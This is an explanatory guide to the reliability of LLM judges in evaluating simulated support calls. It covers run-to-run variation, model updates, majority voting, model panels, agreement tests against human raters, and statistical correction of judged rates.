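A judge usually gives the same verdict again on a clear case but often changes it on a close one. If the support team's realism judge accepts 82% of the calls on Monday and 76% on Friday, any of four things may have changed.

| What changed | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The same model happens to choose different words | Run the same prompt on the same calls again |
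| Template wording | "Does this call sound real?" becomes "Is this call realistic?" | Run both wordings on the same calls |
| Judge model | The provider replaces the model with a newer version | Have both versions score the same calls |
| Dialogs | The simulated customers call again and say different things | Generate several calls per persona and judge each one several times |

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

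Judges are less likely to repeat their verdicts at higher temperatures. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of its scores for the same reply averaged 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Its average scores still ranked the replies in much the same order at every temperature. Their rank correlation with the replies' known levels of sycophancy was about 0.88, though there were only three levels, widely spaced.

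On a shared server, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, where it always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may then differ.

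Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were the same, but in a separate speed test this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

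These small differences have only one chance to affect the verdict if the judge writes just "yes" or "no", but hundreds if it writes a long rationale first, so asking for reasons may make verdicts less repeatable.

A fixed seed, which starts the random choices from the same point each time, doesn't guarantee identical answers either. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort". OpenAI also returns a code, `system_fingerprint`, that changes when it updates its servers, but replies can differ even when the seed, settings and code all match. Microsoft's *reproducible output* calls such variation "not uncommon". SDialog offers stable dialogs from a fixed seed only "backend permitting", meaning if the service running the model allows it.

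Some judges have no usable temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, so a team could set it to 0 and wrongly believe this had an effect. A team that runs an open model on its own hardware has more control. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cites a comparison in which local models could repeat their output when the researchers fixed the seed, batch size and decoding settings.

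SDialog's documentation recommends turning on its cache to speed up repeated runs. Caching is sensible for everyday work, but it hides the variation in the judge's answers, because a second run returns the stored answers from the first.

### How often verdicts flip

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured sampling variation with far more repetition than most studies. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared a pair of answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, at a temperature of 1. For each task,

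flip rate = 1 − (runs that gave the most common verdict / all runs)

If a judge prefers the same answer in 43 of 50 runs, the flip rate is 14%. Two runs picked at random will disagree about a quarter of the time, because either one could be among the seven in the minority.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
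| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Average flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The flip rate averaged 13.6% across both judges, but few tasks were close to that average. Many had no flips or almost none, while 28% had a flip rate above 20%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict came up in only 22 of 50 runs, a flip rate of 56%. The rate could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie. Position bias may account for some of the flips, since the order of the two answers varied at random between runs.

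Yagubyan estimates that a benchmark of 100 such questions would contain about 14 outcomes per run that differ from the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan calls these outcomes incorrect, but the study did not compare them with correct answers.

The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The two answers to a task differed by an average of 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, yet the same judges often picked a winner in direct comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can make a negligible difference look real. The warning is fair, but the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scale had little room to show a difference that the direct comparison may have detected. A single score also had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way.

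These flip rates come from a hard test, since Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality. Judges can be much steadier on other tasks. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash scored conversations against set criteria, and repeated runs at temperature 1 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.886 to 0.969. Their agreement with human raters was lower, between 0.56 and 0.75.

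Consistency also seems to depend on the kind of question. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that, at a temperature of 0, marks for structured questions hardly changed between runs, but marks for whole essays did. Even so, the judge's essay rankings were far closer to its own earlier rankings than to the human ranking, and their rank correlation with the human ranking never exceeded 0.26. Scoring realism is more like marking an essay than marking a structured question, so the support team should expect more flips from its realism judge than from one that checks whether the agent asked for a customer number.

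### Changing the wording or the model

Yagubyan also reworded the judge's template without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten tasks, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those were probably close calls that could have changed even with the original wording, but the result fits what Gupta and Tanwisuth found with three equivalent wordings of a refusal rubric.

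Replacing the judge model has a similar effect. Yagubyan's two judges came from the same company, but their majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks, for a kappa of 0.51.

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a clear change after correction for multiple testing, and both were improvements from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion Qwen3 model. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax update changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Stronger judges were also less sensitive to how finely the scoring scale was divided.

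Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Judges that are each right on about 75% of cases could disagree on half of them if they make their mistakes on different cases.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, to measure how much judges differ in leniency. The table shows how much of the variation in the scores came from each source.

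| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and essay topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being harsher than others overall | 16.7% |
| Judges differing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

At a temperature of 0.7, the choice of judge therefore accounted for about four times as much variation as repeated runs. Running one judge many times reduces the smallest source of variation in the table.

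Updating a model also changed how harshly it scored. In all five updates Sunkavalli tested, the newer model's average score differed from the older one's by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest change, 19 points, was between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The two Sonnet models correlated almost equally with human scores, at 0.51 and 0.53, so a team that monitored only the correlation would have missed the 133-point drop. A proportional drop on a ten-point realism scale would be 1.3 points, which could push many calls below a passing score of 6 even if the calls themselves hadn't changed.

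Sunkavalli suggests keeping a fixed set of items and scoring it again whenever the model may have changed. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. The support team could set aside 100 calls for this and record the exact model version, since a provider may point the same model name at a new version. It should also save the old scores, because a model can become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4, one of Sunkavalli's judges, did halfway through the study.

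### Bloom's checks on its judge

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses simulated conversations to measure how common a known behavior is, whereas Petri is meant for discovering unexpected behavior. A researcher describes the behavior, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model writes scenarios that might bring it out, another plays the user and any software tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed the behavior. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

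In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and gave the same transcripts to 11 judge models (the appendix has 12). Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ones (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on scores of 1 to 3 and 7 to 10. Those ranges matter more for Bloom than the middle of the scale because its main result depends on a threshold. Gupta and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the few transcripts that the judge scored low and people scored high, or the reverse. Some were full of technical jargon, and others showed borderline behavior.

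The two Claude models had an advantage. Gupta and colleagues point out that they refined the judge's prompts by fixing these models' failures, so another model might do better with prompts developed for it. They also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary set, where most transcripts might score 1 or 2. With only 40 transcripts, the uncertainty around the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

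Gupta and colleagues tested repeatability by having judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. They added something unique to every prompt so that the provider couldn't reuse its earlier processing of the same text. The Claude models' scores varied very little, and Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially with extended reasoning turned off. They also varied more on transcripts with higher average scores, which affects how many transcripts reach 7. Consistency alone doesn't make Claude the better judge, because Norman and colleagues' most consistent judge was also heavily biased by position.

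The conversations can also change from run to run. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and scored the results. Scenarios that nearly always or almost never brought out the behavior got similar scores each time, while those with middling averages varied widely. This is partly arithmetic, because a scenario can average close to 10 only if nearly all its scores are high. But one conversation from a middling scenario is still weak evidence of how the tested model usually behaves.

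The score also depends on which model plays the user. In one test, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the instructed model scored only about 1 point higher than the same model without the instruction, compared with about 6 points higher when other models played the user.

The support team can separate the two kinds of variation by having Ruth make five calls and judging each call five times. Suppose the calls average 8, 8, 3, 7 and 4 for realism, and the five scores for any one call never differ by more than a point. Nearly all the variation is then between calls, so the team needs more calls from Ruth rather than more judgements of these five.

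### What repeated voting can fix

When the judge itself is unsteady, the usual remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each run independently returns the judge's usual verdict with probability p = 0.85. In a vote of three, the usual verdict wins if all three runs return it or exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.94

The same reasoning gives 0.97 for a vote of five. Voting can also change the judged rate. The table's last column assumes the judge's usual verdict is yes for 164 of the 200 calls, or 82%.

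| Runs per call | Chance that the usual verdict wins | Expected judged rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% |

With a single run, the random flips don't cancel out, because 164 calls can flip from yes to no and only 36 can flip from no to yes. A team's realism rate could rise by eight points if it moved from one run to five, even with the same calls, template and judge. Reports of any judged rate should therefore include the number of runs per call.

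Real judges gain less from voting than this calculation suggests, because their flips are concentrated on a few hard cases. In Yagubyan's data, a vote of three runs matched the 50-run majority about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. Three runs would have been enough for 95% if every task had the average flip rate of 13.6%. For tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. When a judge is evenly split on a case, no number of runs will settle it, and the case is best labeled "uncertain".

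Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs at a temperature of 0 for any evaluation, 20 for a publication and 50 for a major decision such as releasing a model. Those numbers are probably too high for a temperature of 0, since the calculation behind them used runs at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan also suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs and adding more only where the verdicts are split. For 200 calls, five runs each plus another 20 on the 40 most divided calls would take 1,800 judgements, compared with 5,000 if every call had 25 runs.

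Voting can't correct a systematic error. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". If the judge that treats apologies as refusals makes that mistake in 85% of runs on a call with a harmless apology, a majority vote of three runs will be wrong 94% of the time, and a vote of five 97%.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors are correlated across repeated runs. For votes among runs of a single Qwen3 model on LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that every run makes the same mistakes. For MiniMax it was 0.66 to 0.71. Estimates of the vote's accuracy on LLMBar were typically off by about 8 points when they treated the runs as independent, and by less than 1 point when they included the correlation.

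Yang and colleagues' main example is less convincing. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, and they attribute the tiny gain to correlated errors. But a judge that is right less than half the time should get worse with independent votes, falling to about 43% with five, so correlation can't explain why the gain was so small.

### When a panel of models helps

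A panel of different models could correct an error that one model makes every time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Under those conditions, three judges that are each right on 85% of calls would be right on 94% as a panel. But if all three make the same mistakes, such as rejecting the same abusive callers as unrealistic, the panel is still right on only 85%.

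Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, using 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

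effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise the result above 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

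The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge. Kohli takes this as evidence against large panels, but a team can identify the best judge only if it already has human labels. Without those labels, a panel at least keeps the team from relying on one of the weaker judges alone.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels for online shops, is more favourable to panels. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

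Panels are also expensive, since every judge has to read every call. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, had five models compare about 11,000 pairs of multi-turn dialogs, then trained one small model on their verdicts. The training also estimated how reliable each judge was. On 600 everyday dialogs, the small model matched people's choices 81.9% of the time when ties were left out, slightly more than any of the four larger judges it was compared with. When ties counted, it did slightly worse than three of them. The method assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, so the small model would learn any error that all five share as if it were correct.

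Disagreement within a panel can still help decide which calls a person should read. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. Their unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong about once in 11 items, whereas the rate would have been about once in 5,000 if the judges had made their errors independently. The support team could start with the calls that divide its panel, but it should also read a sample of the unanimous ones.

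## How should a judge be checked against people and its results reported?

The support team should have several people label a sample of calls that nobody used in writing the judge's template, compare those labels with the judge's, and use the errors to correct the judged rate. High agreement isn't enough, because a judge can match people's labels in nine cases out of ten and still produce a rate almost three times the true one.

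### What human agreement can establish

Human labels are the natural standard when the criterion concerns people's impressions. If "realistic" means that experienced support staff would take a call for a real one, their answers determine whether it is realistic. If it means that a real customer made the call, human opinion may be a bad standard, because people who only read the Turing test transcripts in Rathi and colleagues' study did no better than guessing. The event record is a better standard than human labels for whether the agent verified an account.

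Disagreement among people limits how closely a judge can match their ratings. Suppose each person's realism rating combines a view shared by all the raters with some noise of their own, and two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. A judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would correlate at √0.5, or about 0.71, with either person. A judge that correlates at 0.6 is therefore only about 0.11 below the ceiling. For the same reason, a judge can agree with people better than they agree with each other, and this isn't evidence of superhuman judgement.

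The choice of human judges also matters. Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 20 collections of human labels and found that how well the models matched the labels varied with the property being judged, the expertise of the human judges, and whether a person or a model had written the text. Support staff, unlike lay raters, know what real callers are like, so the two groups can label the same call differently without either misreading it. The team should choose judges who suit its claim, using support staff if it claims that the calls resemble its own, and lay people if it claims that an ordinary listener wouldn't notice anything odd.

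Many published checks are too small to show precisely how well a judge agrees with people. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 with human labels on 50 samples of everyday dialog. The correlation was 0.34 for intentionality, 0.35 for style, and above 0.5 for two other criteria. With 50 cases, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.57. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) used 70 dialogs and blinded raters, and its correlation of 0.34 for ethical guidance has a range almost as wide.

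Rare answers make the problem worse. If 10 of 50 calls contain a refusal and the judge finds nine of them, its sensitivity (the share of true yes cases it labels yes) is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

A sample that the researchers chose and labelled themselves is even weaker evidence. They wrote the template, know what answer they expect, and may share an understanding of the criterion that the instructions leave out. They may also pick clear examples. However, they know best what they meant to measure, and a quick check can identify a very poor judge. If the judge gets eight of the first 20 calls wrong, there is no need to label 200 more. A judge that passes still needs a proper check.

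### Could the judge replace one of the raters?

An agreement figure doesn't come with a pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one: the judge should represent the group about as well as one of its members does. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, compare how well the judge and the absent person match the others.
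3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

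Suppose the judge does at least as well as an absent colleague on 80 of 100 judgments, and the colleague does at least as well as the judge on 88, with ties counting for both. The judge's 8-point deficit is clearly within the 20-point margin for experts, so it would probably win under that margin, but the deficit is not clearly within the 10-point margin for crowd workers.

Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a human annotator, and the test's margin is widest where human labels are most valuable. Calderon and colleagues justify the wider margin on the grounds that experts are expensive. This is reasonable if the alternative is no labels, but less so if a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

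They ran six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. At least one model passed, with some form of prompt, on every dataset except MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on MT-Bench more often than people agreed with each other. The MT-Bench sample was small, so the test may have lacked the power to pass a good judge. Still, the same kind of data can support different conclusions about whether model judges are good enough, depending on the standard used.

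The original test needs the same people to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each (three, for example), and swaps one for the judge's label. It then compares agreement before and after the swap. The judge passes if the swap raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. If the human agreement coefficient is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and must stay below 0.44 after the swap, so the agreement coefficient must stay above 0.56.

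Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, 95 passed (47%). Trying five methods also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck, so a team should choose its prompt using calls that are not in the test. About 100 items were often enough.

When people barely agree, there is little consensus for a judge's scores to match, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass even if its scores don't reflect the views of a smaller group. If most raters are young and find an elderly caller's manner implausible, a judge whose scores match theirs will do well. Running the test separately for each group would reveal this, if each group has enough raters.

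### When both answers are reasonable

Sometimes people disagree because the call supports either answer. Ruth hesitates convincingly but gives her details in perfect order, so a rater could defend both "real" and "not real" but has to pick one. Two raters with the same opinion may then pick differently, and a judge that chooses the less popular label is marked wrong even though its answer is defensible.

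*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares this forced choice with letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option also works, if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

When some calls get both a yes and a no, the team can report the realism rate as a range instead of a single number. If 120 of 200 calls get only a yes, 50 only a no and 30 both, the rate is between 60% and 75%. That range reflects the criterion's vagueness, so scoring more calls won't narrow it.

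But more options don't always help. In pilot studies for UPHELD, a collection of dialogs, raters treated "reasonable" as a yes-or-no question and struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another. A small pilot can show which kind of question suits a criterion.

### Tests on conversations

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that most benchmarks for judges use simple questions and answers. Judges have done worse on conversations, partly because of flaws in the tests.

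The lowest figures come from the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), a competition described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Entrants used open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters to score 120 conversations between students and chatbots on ten qualities. The organisers' baseline, a prompted Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.168.

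Even the average of 0.168 overstates the baseline's performance, because it ignores minus signs. The baseline's correlations of −0.11 for trust and −0.10 for skill were counted as positive. With the signs restored, the average is 0.12. The baseline did better on overall quality (0.38) and on avoiding repetition (0.39). All the entries also favoured the chatbot Mistral, which people ranked much lower.

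But the human scores were an unreliable standard. Raters had to judge separately whether the chatbot seemed skilled, talented and capable, qualities few people could tell apart. The baseline's template instead asked whether the chatbot gave accurate and relevant information, and it used the same wording for skill and talent. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), who entered the competition, add in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* that some scales changed between the training and test data and that each conversation had only one rating. Without a second rating, nobody can tell how closely another person would have agreed with the first rater.

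*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) used stronger judges and, for most languages, two human raters. It generated 38,400 dialogs between simulated users and eight chatbots in six languages. People then checked 100 dialogs per language for eight kinds of fault and gave each dialog an overall score. GPT-4.1's overall scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.47. In English, agreement between the two raters (Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance) was 0.74 for factual errors, 0.48 for lack of empathy and 0.28 for repetition.

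The judges recognised faultless dialogs well but identified faults poorly. *MEDAL* measures this with F1, which is high only if a judge finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it assigns that label. For empathy and common sense, the two weakest judges scored above 0.95 on "no fault" and below 0.20 on "fault". Even the best judges scored below 0.4 on faults of empathy, common sense and relevance, while the human raters did much better. GPT-4.1 had also helped select the dialogs, so the sample contains more of the faults it can detect, which probably inflates its scores.

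The same raters scored the simulated users for human-likeness, and 98% of the dialogs got a 4 or 5 out of 5. This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, since another model had already screened the users' turns, and the raters weren't comparing them with real users.

UPHELD has the most human labels. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to produce about 800 conversations, including customer service calls. Models then wrote alternatives to individual turns, and five people compared each alternative with the writer's version. This produced 30,715 sets of five labels, or about 153,600 labels in all, although the abstract mentions 36,000 annotations.

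The judges' correlations with people ranged from 0.23 to 0.40 for content and from 0.15 to 0.35 for style. A simple measure of similarity in meaning, which compares numerical representations of the two turns, reached 0.58 for content. The comparison somewhat favored this measure, because people were rating resemblance to the writer's turn, which the measure uses directly, whereas the abstract describes the judges as working without a reference. But giving the judges the human raters' instructions lowered their correlations further, so the missing reference may not fully explain the gap.

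Subasic and colleagues also sorted the items by how many of the five people chose the most common label. The table shows how well the judges agreed with that label.

| People who chose the most common label | Judge using a 1-to-5 scale | Yes/no judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four of five | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Judges did best where people agreed, so part of their apparent error comes from hard cases. But the 1-to-5 judge reached only 0.63 even when all five people gave the same answer, a shortfall that human disagreement can't explain.

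Combining the judges with older metrics in a trained model raised the correlation for content to 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.23 on conversations from another source, so a correction learned on one set of dialogs may not work on another.

*HEART* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In emotional support conversations, judges and people chose the same reply in about 80% of pairs, as often as two people did. But the support team needs its judge to find a fault it hasn't been told about in one long dialog, which is harder than choosing between two replies.

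### Correcting a judged rate

Once a team knows how often its judge is wrong in each direction, it can correct the rate the judge reports. In *SARSteer*, for example, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests. People checked 500 of the judge's labels without knowing which model had replied or what the judge had decided.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
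|---|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

Agreement is 90.8% and kappa is 0.81, which most researchers would accept. Taking "unsafe" as the yes answer, the judge labels 183 of the 186 true yes cases yes, a sensitivity of 0.984. It labels 271 of the 314 true no cases no, a specificity of 0.863.

The judge's yes answers are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

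judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge labels 20% of a new set unsafe, the estimated true rate is (0.20 + 0.863 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.863 − 1), or about 7.4%. In a set of 1,000 replies, about 74 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag 73 of them. It would also flag about 127 of the 926 safe replies, so nearly two-thirds of the 200 flagged replies would be safe.

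The size of the correction depends on how common unsafe replies are. In the original 500, the judge marked 45% as unsafe and the true figure was 37%, a much smaller relative error. At a judged rate of 10%, the formula gives −4%, which is impossible. Chance could produce this, but it may also mean that the judge raises false alarms less often on the new replies than on the original 500.

The 7.4% is itself uncertain, because both error rates come from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

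[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

where p is the judged rate in n new cases, t is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true no and true yes cases that people labelled. With the adjustments, a judged rate of 20% gives these 95% intervals.

| New replies | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0% to 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% to 12% |
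| Unlimited | 3% to 11% |

With 200 replies, an ordinary interval that treats the judge as perfect would run from 15% to 26%, which excludes the best estimate. The last row shows that running the judge on more replies soon stops reducing the uncertainty. The team then needs more human labels, mostly of safe replies, because false alarms cause nearly all the remaining uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many cases of each kind to add.

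The labelled sample must include calls to which the judge answered no, or the team can't estimate sensitivity.

### When the judge errs differently on two systems

The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new set as in the labelled one. The 43 false alarms in Lin and colleagues' sample give a reason to doubt this. In each, the model clearly refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. A system that explains its refusals will therefore set off more false alarms than one that refuses without explanation.

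Suppose two systems give unsafe replies equally often, but only System B explains its refusals. The figures are invented, except that the last row uses the error rates from the 500 labels.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 10% | 10% |
| Safe replies that the judge flags | 5% | 22% |
| Judged unsafe | 14.3% | 29.6% |
| After correction | 0.8% | 18.8% |

The correction widens the measured gap between two equally safe systems from 15 points to 18, because the formula divides the error by sensitivity + specificity − 1.

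Lin and colleagues argue that their judge errs almost entirely towards "unsafe", which makes each reported rate an upper bound. It does not follow, as they also argue, that their method's benefit is if anything larger than it looks. The benefit is a difference between two rates, so it could be smaller than it looks if the judge raised enough extra false alarms on the undefended models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this failure with real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's responses to biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. After both models' scores were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma's estimated accuracy was 33 points lower with one judge and 22 points lower with the other, and neither interval for the difference came near zero. Both judges were much worse at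 grading Gemma's responses. For one of them, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's responses and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information.

Fiedler recommends calculating that figure separately for each system before using the same correction for more than one. The figure can warn of a problem, but it can't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and their figures did not clearly differ, but the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen.

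A safer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels for each system. Suppose people find that 12% of 100 labelled replies are unsafe, while the judge flags 20% of those 100 and 22% of all 1,000. The estimate is 12% plus some or all of the 2-point difference between the judge's two rates, giving at most 14%. The method adds less of that difference when the judge is weaker, so a useless judge leaves the human figure almost unchanged. In Fiedler's biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

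Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it stays correct when unsafe replies are more common in the new set than in the labelled one, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. But the older formula stays correct only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. A team comparing two versions of an agent can't assume that they are, so it should label calls from both versions.

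### Why 100 calls may count as 27

These intervals also assume that cases are independent. If ten simulated customers each call ten times, the 100 calls are not independent, because each customer's calls share a persona, a problem and the habits of the model playing that customer. If the judge rates one call unrealistic, it will probably do the same for several others from that customer.

The formula for judges with correlated errors also applies to calls from the same customer. If verdicts on the same customer's calls have a correlation of 0.3, ten calls from one customer count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent calls, and all 100 count as about 27. A realism rate of 82% would then have a margin of error of about 14 or 15 points instead of 7 or 8. If each customer's ten calls always got the same verdict, the 100 calls would count as only ten independent calls.

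Published tests have this structure too. The 120 test conversations in DSTC12 came from six students, the dialogs in *MEDAL* started from 4,800 opening messages, and SDialog's use case had 20 customers who called each agent ten times.

The best remedy is to simulate more customers and have each one make fewer calls. To compute the interval, the team can resample whole customers instead of single calls, though the interval will be rough with only ten customers. When the same customers call two agents, the team should keep each customer's calls to both agents together while resampling, which usually makes the comparison more precise.

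### A procedure for the support team

1. **Define the criterion.** Write down which speaker it concerns, which part of the call counts, and what to do when both answers are reasonable. Have two people try it on 20 calls and rewrite whatever they read differently.
2. **Label a held-out sample.** At least three people should label the calls independently, without seeing the judge's answers. Draw the calls at random from every system in the comparison, and keep any customer whose calls helped to shape the template out of the sample. Add calls until there are enough true yes and true no cases to estimate both error rates.
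3. **Fix the template, model version, settings and threshold.** If any of them changes later, run the new judge on the labelled calls again. The human labels remain usable.
4. **Repeat the runs.** Use the same number of runs and the same voting rule on the labelled calls as on the new ones, since a majority of five runs can have different error rates from a single run.
5. **Correct the rate.** Report the raw and corrected figures for each system, with an interval that covers both the human labels and the clustering of calls by customer. If sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero, report the human rate alone.
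6. **Publish the prompts and the errors.** Include the full template, the agreement between the human raters, the number of unreadable answers, a few typical mistakes, and the four counts for each system. Lin and colleagues printed their four counts, which is why any reader can work out that a judged 20% may mean 7.4%.
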